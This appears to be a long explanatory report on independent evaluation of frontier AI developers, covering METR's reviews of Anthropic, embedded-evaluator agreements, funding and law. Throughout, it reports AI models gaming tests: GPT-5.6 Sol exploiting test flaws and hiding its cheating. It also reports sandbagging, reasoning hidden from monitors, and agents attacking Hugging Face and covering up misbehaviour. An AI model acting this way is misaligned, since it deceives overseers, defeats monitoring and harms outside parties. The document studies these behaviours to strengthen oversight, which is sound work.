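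METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, samples of data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could ask staff questions and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint. It also had its own measurements of what Claude models can do. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors, the software meant to detect misbehaviour, but decided its own dataset didn't match the behaviours they target.

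METR agreed that the risk was low but found some of the reasoning overconfident. Anthropic had argued that a model with a deceptive plan would have to work it out in its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning, where monitors could find it. METR replied that a model might easily hide a motive or recognise a test without any written reasoning. If so, good behaviour in Anthropic's tests is weaker evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. METR still thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities.

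METR also doubted that Anthropic had found the limit of those abilities. It thought a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts, might make Opus 4 reliable at many software tasks that take a person an hour. It rejected Anthropic's argument that a model would gain little by sandbagging, pointing out that a misaligned model might wait for a better opportunity. METR rated both objections as minor because the scaffold would be impractical and serious sabotage would require far more than hour-long tasks.

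An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant and nine minor, partly because Anthropic revised its report in response. The revisions improved the report, but readers couldn't see how much correction its first draft had needed. METR (2026) addressed this in March by publishing separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an account of how they differed.

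The redactions in 2025 were small. Anthropic marked each one and asked METR to judge publicly whether they were justified, and METR found that they were. The only redactions that affected METR's assessment concerned differences between models, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. (Effective compute is the computing needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms.) METR could not directly verify that estimate.

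### Written assurances

Some of the facts METR needs don't appear in any of the model's outputs. A developer might have trained the model to do worse on certain tests, or might know of a technique that makes it much more capable. METR therefore asks developers to confirm a list of assumptions in writing. It introduced this "assurance checklist" in 2025 for its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

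The public could not read the whole exchange. Lucas Sato of METR explained in a forum comment that METR's public report on GPT-5 left out some of the checklist's details and wording, and that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. METR did publish the similar list that it sent to Anthropic. Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability;
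- the model had not sandbagged at any point in its training, as far as suitable monitoring could tell;
- the chain of thought that METR saw was complete, and Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misaligned behaviour;
- METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen.

These questions cover much of what can make a low score misleading. The answers also support METR's other evidence. METR had used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. That reading would be much weaker evidence if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and only OpenAI could know whether it had.

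A written answer puts the developer on record. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, which makes lying riskier. But a developer can give a wrong answer in good faith. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report. The correction strengthened METR's main objection, because a model under such pressure may learn to keep suspicious reasoning out of its chain of thought.

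METR tried to check the other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic let METR contact staff privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is very little evidence. An interview also might not have caught the mistake about training, since Anthropic itself had to investigate to find it. Anthropic has not published its answers.

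### A conclusion METR accepted on other evidence

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic argument, that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Its argument also did not address the possibility that AI could speed up AI research dangerously well before it could do all of the work.

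METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, namely METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of reports is stronger evidence than usual here because people outside Anthropic had been using the model for months, and anyone who had automated a field would have had good reason to say so. This kind of evidence from outside users doesn't exist for a model that only its developer can use.

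A reader who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would therefore be misled about how good Anthropic's case was. METR grades the evidence and the conclusion separately, which prevents this for people who read past the headline. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, METR reached a similar verdict in October 2026 on the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report, questioning the methods but accepting that the risk was low.

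### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR itself tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and the test illustrates how much a grader can miss without transcripts. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided programmatic access to the final checkpoint and to the model's unedited chain of thought, among other things.

The test measures a model's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task that the model completes half the time. The horizon is in human working time, so it doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

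METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested on the same scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, Sol exploited flaws in the testing software, found solutions it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | What this assumes |
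|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Left out | About 71 hours | The model would have done about as well on these tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Finding a shortcut is as good as doing the work |

The range is so wide because the higher estimates lie far beyond the longest tasks tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completes 55% of eight-hour tasks and that its success rate falls ten points each time task length doubles. It reaches 50% after half a doubling, at about 11 hours. Now suppose that counting the cheating as success raises its rate on eight-hour tasks to 80%, and that the rate then falls only six points per doubling. It now reaches 50% after five doublings, at 256 hours, although nobody has tested the model on a task anywhere near that long.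 METR doesn't consider any of its three figures reliable.

A grader who received only Sol's final answers would probably have reported the highest figure, because an automatic test also passes stolen solutions. A careful grader might have noticed a few suspicious answers, such as code that matched the reference solution exactly, but could not have known how many others there were. If OpenAI had run the test and removed the suspicious runs first, the same grader would have reported about 71 hours.

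With the transcripts, METR could identify much of the cheating and publish all three estimates. Cheating affected the estimate far more than it had for GPT-5.4, whose estimate roughly halved once reviewers removed the shortcuts. But a transcript of a model cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task without cheating. METR's usual rule assumes that it couldn't. That is fair when comparing products but could be dangerous in a safety assessment, because a very capable model that takes every available shortcut would get a low score. However, any cheating METR missed would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks would resolve much of this uncertainty, but a grader needs access to the model to do that.

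### Records of an incident

Investigators of an incident have to work from whatever records survive, whereas an evaluator can repeat a test. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR published what it called a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour. In late July, it had set out the questions outside investigators of such incidents should try to answer, what access they might need, and how they should share their findings.

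These investigators rely heavily on the records being complete. A developer may hand over only some of its logs, and its monitoring may have missed things. Staff from METR and the research group Redwood spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The agents may also have interfered with the evidence. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had begun to cover up misbehaviour, and it argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as other security-critical systems.

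Sol tried to hide its cheating, which suggests that this is a practical concern. An agent's account of its actions can help explain its motives, but investigators need to compare that account with records the agent couldn't have altered. After an attack on another company, an obvious source is the victim's server logs, which the developer doesn't control.

### Can the public rely on evidence it cannot see?

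METR's most ambitious review so far is one of the hardest for outsiders to check. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's description, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its access included test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI.

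METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

The private data changed what the public learned. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR used data that included unreleased models and estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The two estimates are compatible, so the difference matters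 less than how it arose. A developer can understate its progress by leaving out its newest models, even if every number it reports is correct.

METR discounted some of what it found in the private records. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the employees had put little effort into their answers, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An outsider given only the poll results, without this context, might have given them much more weight.

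Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. This is a serious argument, though it applies more clearly to the technical causes of the speed-up than to its size.

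Buck, a researcher at Redwood, has proposed the term "evidence-laundering" for reviews that turn private evidence into public conclusions. He doesn't mean it as an insult and expects to replace it because it sounds like one. He uses it for reports whose conclusions depend on facts they don't state, such as an assurance that things look fine based on private facts. He excludes published measurements that readers can't repeat, because readers know what they are being asked to believe. He considers METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report to be evidence-laundering.

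Without such reviews, there is often only the company's word to go on, but a respected reviewer can make a conclusion seem better established than it is. A reader of Buck's post compared the reviewers to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron for fear of losing the client. Buck agreed that the tension is worrying, though he said Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers. METR takes no payment for its assessments but needs developers to keep giving it access.

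Developers have also often had a say in what reviewers publish. OpenAI's contracts require outside testers to submit their work for approval, and METR disclosed in its post on Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Anthropic also reviewed METR's 2025 report before publication but asked for no changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was better in this respect because the participating companies had no right to approve it. Even so, METR cautions that it did not design the project to provide robust accountability.

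METR's published record is the best evidence that its reviews are more than a formality. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and one of the company's public reports an understatement, and Anthropic allowed both judgements to be published. This is good evidence that METR is independent, but an independent reviewer can still misread the data. METR said its view of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more detailed information.

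Buck also describes a dilemma about how reviewers should treat information that a developer withholds. If they assume the worst, the developer has a reason to disclose more, but people inside the company may dismiss the review as ignorant, as happened when the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little. If they give their best guess, a developer that is doing worse than anyone suspects gains by staying silent. METR mostly gives its best guess and reports separately whether the evidence supports the developer's claim, which keeps some pressure on the developer to disclose.

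A second reviewer with the same access would help more than further assurances from the first. That reviewer could read the full 100 pages and report whether the redacted evidence supports METR's conclusions, without publishing any of it. thezvi suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena would also stop Anthropic from choosing who reads it.

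## Who should be trusted to evaluate: the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the law

METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on records that Anthropic chose to share. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations in November, and critics accused it of retreating from its promise. Each company chose its own evaluators, and most of the rules that might have guided the choice are voluntary or very new.

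### From a promise to two sets of terms

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Amodei wanted the evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

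Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

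Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October, and OpenAI announced its own on 16 November. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and the news site Infobae describe Anthropic's agreement with METR. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, quotes at length from the announcements by OpenAI and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic to Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, the most detailed of OpenAI's four.

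| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six staff, with company computers and office space | Six staff, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
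| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Talking to staff | Employees may speak as they would to a colleague working on risk, outside the excluded categories | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo informs OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
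| Redactions | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Right to object | METR may say publicly whether a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

### What METR may see at Anthropic

The arrangements differ most in what the evaluator can see by default. METR may see whatever one of Anthropic's risk assessors could see, apart from the listed exclusions, whereas Apollo may see only what OpenAI has agreed to provide. An evaluator who has to request each record must already know that it exists, but evaluators often find out what they need only once they start looking. In 2025, Anthropic corrected a statement about its training only after METR asked for details.

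One of Anthropic's exclusions, model architecture, could still hide something important. A model's architecture, or internal design, is commercially valuable, but it can affect whether the model reasons in text that people can read. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, publicly backed a proposal that the industry avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers instead of words. An evaluator who can't ask about architecture might learn only indirectly that a model had switched to neuralese.

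It is also too early to know how narrow the redaction categories are. METR published its review of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating on 5 November, three weeks after the new terms. But METR had begun that work in August, and Anthropic could redact anything non-public from it, a much broader power than the one it announced in October.

These terms apply only to METR, the one evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is building. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

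Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. Some caution is reasonable, since a new evaluator might reveal a secret by mistake. But Anthropic has also said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please the company it is reviewing. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by publishing in advance the criteria for expanding an evaluator's rights, and by making sure they don't depend on the evaluator's findings.

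### What OpenAI's four agreements allow

In its announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the evaluation. The assessors do very different work under the four agreements.

Apollo will examine four claims: that OpenAI's training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These are good claims to examine, partly because Apollo could find that one is false. The claim about internal use will be the hardest to confirm, because an attempt that OpenAI failed to log would look the same as no attempt.

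METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring data. Because OpenAI chose the run by size, it is hard to accuse it of picking one that would look good, but a model could have learned worse habits in a smaller run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI admits that the assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. In October, METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

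Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. Such work can make a model safer, but it is closer to consulting than to independent assessment. According to Mother Jones, Transluce, a research lab that evaluates models for safety risks, has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

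Critics compared these arrangements with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

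On any ordinary reading, the agreements fall short of "employee-like access", because an employee doesn't normally need permission to ask a colleague a question. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that it and others signed in late September, and didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge. The agreements may still produce valuable evidence, because METR could learn more about misaligned behaviour from examining one training run closely than from a brief look at everything.

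The rule on what employees say could affect Apollo's most useful discoveries. For example, an engineer might mention to Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo finds the gap in the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The rule guards against publishing a misunderstanding as fact, but readers may learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

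### Evaluators who meet only some of the criteria

Anthropic has proposed conditions for a good evaluator. As Infobae summarises them, evaluators need the expertise to analyse a system and notice when a test has failed, financial and operational independence from the developer, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish what they find. These criteria are sensible and also useful for judging Anthropic's and OpenAI's choices. Many evaluators meet only some of them.

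Expertise is of limited use without access. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has some of the world's most experienced testers, examined the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. OpenAI then said it had fixed a problem with them and that, in its own tests, the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to help with attacks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute was unable to verify the final configuration properly. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word about the version it released.

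Expertise is also hard for outsiders to judge. Testing laboratories in other fields take part in proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose true values it knows. A regulator could test AI evaluators similarly by giving them a model, or a set of training records, with a planted fault and counting how many find it. This would test Anthropic's condition that evaluators notice when an evaluation has failed, and it would be more informative than a list of their staff's previous employers.

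An evaluator's competence includes keeping developers' information secure. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later systematically probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information. This gives developers some grounds to worry about leaks, and METR's disclosure makes it easier to judge how well it handles such incidents.

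An expert may have too strong an interest in the result. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings. Few outsiders knew as much about how such models fail. But each company might want to embarrass its rival, or might go easy on it because the rival was about to publish results too. The former medallists who marked OpenAI's olympiad proofs had the expertise, but OpenAI had hired them. The olympiad's organisers were independent and had experts to rely on, but they lacked access to the models.

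A company can influence an evaluator that takes no money from it. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments. They told readers that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But Reuters reports that they also acknowledged making choices partly because they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern is understandable, but it means that an evaluator can soften a report without any payment, threat or request, because it wants to be able to investigate the next incident.

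Evaluators may get access without the freedom to publish what they find. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some of the technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers could learn that the monitoring had serious flaws but could not tell how much the summary left out.

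By contrast, a critic who has no agreement with the developer can publish anything but may know very little. AI Lab Watch was free to publish its low grade for Google's security, but it had little information from the company.

Of the four criteria, freedom to publish is the easiest for outsiders to check, as long as evaluators may at least say when something is missing. In its report on the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that no participating company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted otherwise. Every embedded evaluator could publish a similar sentence without risking trade secrets, and readers should take into account a developer's refusal to allow it.

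### What evaluators do with their access

Even an evaluator who meets all four criteria can come away with poor evidence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the problem in its title, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates it. OpenAI first offered the researchers two days on site, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had been less persistent, they would have based their conclusions on incomplete records despite having access.

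The researchers also had too many records to read themselves, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as writing that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones fairly concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study", and METR itself called the investigation brief. But the researchers also disclosed how they had done the analysis. This told readers more than a bare claim of full access to the transcripts would have, although that claim would have sounded more authoritative.

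Access to a company provides evidence only when an evaluator uses it to check a particular claim. If OpenAI claims that its monitors catch attempts at subversion, for example, an evaluator could secretly insert 50 such attempts among ordinary activity and report how many the monitors caught. If they caught 45, readers would learn much more about the monitors than from a report that staff cooperated during a month-long visit. Evaluators should therefore report which claims they tested, which records they requested but did not receive, and what result would have changed their minds.

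### Who should pay

METR depends on donations and takes no payment from developers for its assessments, including its report on the Hugging Face attack. According to CNBC (2026), it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months in 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Relying on donations lets METR publish an unwelcome finding without losing a customer. However, METR said in an earlier statement, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and free computing credits.

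Donations have their own drawbacks, because donors may have strong views about AI, or investments in it, and can stop giving at any time. Donations also don't yet support a large profession. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six who work at Anthropic are more than a tenth of the organisation, and METR has agreed to work at OpenAI too. Anthropic requires METR's team there to work separately from the rest of METR's staff, which protects secrets but makes a small organisation less flexible. If developers insisted that no evaluator serve two labs, there might not be enough evaluators.

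Anthropic directly pays Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to work as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic says it does this because the task is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, agrees that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. But his firm is in a difficult position, because Accenture sells services to many companies and Anthropic could be a valuable customer long after this assessment ends.

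A company can pay for an evaluation without controlling the result. Google commissioned Epoch AI to test Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath, but left editorial control to Epoch AI. The arrangement worked partly because Epoch AI agreed the terms before anyone knew the score, and because the commission was a small part of its work. An evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would find it harder to use the same contractual freedom. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might ask "Is my business going to dry up?" after giving an unfavourable report.

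For-profit evaluators can at least grow fast. Vals AI, which tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and raised $40 million in August. But its investors will expect revenue, and AI developers are obvious customers. Goodfire has a sharper conflict of interest. According to Mowshowitz, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it is awkward for an evaluator to judge a company that might one day buy it.

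Developers could pay evaluators through a shared fund, so that no evaluator receives its fee directly from the company it evaluates. Each developer could contribute according to, say, its spending on computing. This would help much less if developers still chose their evaluators, because an evaluator would know that a harsh report could send the next job to someone else. The fund should therefore assign the evaluators as well, perhaps by drawing lots among those with the right expertise and no conflict of interest.

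Public funding has the same advantage and gives the evaluator a duty to the public, but governments change their priorities. Donald Trump, for example, has praised AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" as US president, and may not want to pay for much outside oversight of them. A pool financed by compulsory fees and run independently of both the companies and the sitting government looks like the best long-term option. Until such a pool exists, donations are probably the least bad source of money for investigating serious risks, and company payment is acceptable for narrower tests if the contract protects publication in advance.

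### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company depend on its staff to tell them which records matter. Von Arx told the US broadcaster NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Around the start of October 2026, weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them say the company told them they were dismissed for their contact with outside safety organisations.

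Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor how its agents think.

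Mikita Balesni gives a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies doing. Jasmine Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove her access.

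OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it claims that an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers it fired had described in their open letter. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ republished, that the three had violated policies more than once and had mishandled information beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its commitment to embedded evaluators. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no more specific reasons. METR declined to comment.

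Nobody outside the company can tell who is right. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for withholding details of an employment case, and the researchers know only what it told them. The accounts also overlap more than the angry exchange suggests. Wang agrees that she still had access to the inbox, and OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went beyond contact with an evaluator implies that the contact was part of the misconduct.

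The effect on evaluators doesn't depend much on who is right. Other employees have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved METR, and they don't know exactly which conversations were not allowed. Balesni wrote that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. A cautious employee might now answer an evaluator's questions accurately but volunteer nothing. The evaluator would then hear fewer warnings and could wrongly conclude that there were fewer problems.

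The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The approved list in the November agreements partly does this, because the people on it know they may talk. But an employee with a serious worry may not be on the list, and under Apollo's terms OpenAI would learn of the conversation early on. Anthropic's terms are better here, since its staff don't need individual approval, but permission to talk doesn't by itself protect them afterwards.

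Evaluators could reduce the risk by choosing whom to interview at random from a full staff list. If METR privately interviewed 40 people this way, managers would struggle to work out who had raised a particular problem, and the company would have less influence over what METR heard. An open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators, signed by more than 200 researchers including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, calls for protection from retaliation, according to Reuters. Anthropic should add this protection to its four conditions, which don't mention it.

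### Government institutes and a proposal for auditors

Government institutes avoid some of these problems. They don't need a developer's money, and their staff can sometimes see classified information about weapons or cyberattacks that a company's own testers can't. In 2024, the US and UK institutes jointly evaluated a model before its release for the first time, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they published an unflattering finding, that jailbreaks could get the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented.

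But that test took place under a voluntary agreement. The GPT-5.5 case shows that under such an agreement, the developer can release a model even if a government institute runs out of time or can't test the final version. Public status gives an institute independence and a mandate, but only a legal right of access would put it in a stronger position than METR.

AVERI, which took part in Google's double-blind pilot, wants to build a profession of private auditors instead. It launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI. AVERI's founding paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, had 47 co-authors and defined four AI Assurance Levels, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The levels range from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if a company tries to deceive the auditor.

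A scale like this would make reports easier to compare. At present, "independent assessment" can describe both Goodfire's help with OpenAI's training and METR's work at Anthropic. If each report had to state its level, readers could see how much the evaluator was able to check. The levels measure how much assurance an audit gives, but a company that chose and paid its auditor could still look for a lenient one at any level.

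### What the rules require

The European Union has gone furthest in describing what an evaluator needs. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for external evaluators with suitable expertise and adequate security. It also calls for "appropriate" access, but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access to define it. At the lowest level, the evaluator can only query the model and receives minimal information. The middle level adds some access to the model's internal workings and substantial information, and the highest provides full access to the model and comprehensive information.

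METR's access at Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. METR can talk to staff and use internal tools, which suggests the highest level, but it can't learn about the architecture. The levels also don't cover publication. An evaluator could have the highest level of access and still be unable to tell the public what a company had removed, as METR and Redwood were in their test of OpenAI's monitoring.

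In the United States, the policy non-profit Fathom has promoted independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government would license to test whether companies meet safety criteria. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two related bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up what CNBC calls a "first-in-the-nation framework" for these organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic supported both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them.

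Licensing mainly addresses whether auditors are qualified. A registry lets the public see who claims to be an auditor, but it is evidence of competence only if the state tests applicants and removes those who do bad work. In July, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bring verification organisations into federal law. OpenAI has said it supports that part of the bill.

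The White House Accord, which Trump and the leading AI companies signed on 29 September, applies nationally but is voluntary, though Trump calls it "morally binding". The one-page document encourages companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but, as Reuters points out, does not specify how to conduct the reviews. It therefore sets no standard for independence, access or qualifications. OpenAI could cite its November agreements as fulfilling the accord, but it could also have cited much weaker ones.

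Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators may come to depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their favour. Licensing alone would not remove that danger. If developers could choose among several licensed evaluators, the most lenient would have an advantage unless the government checked the evaluators' work or assigned them to developers.
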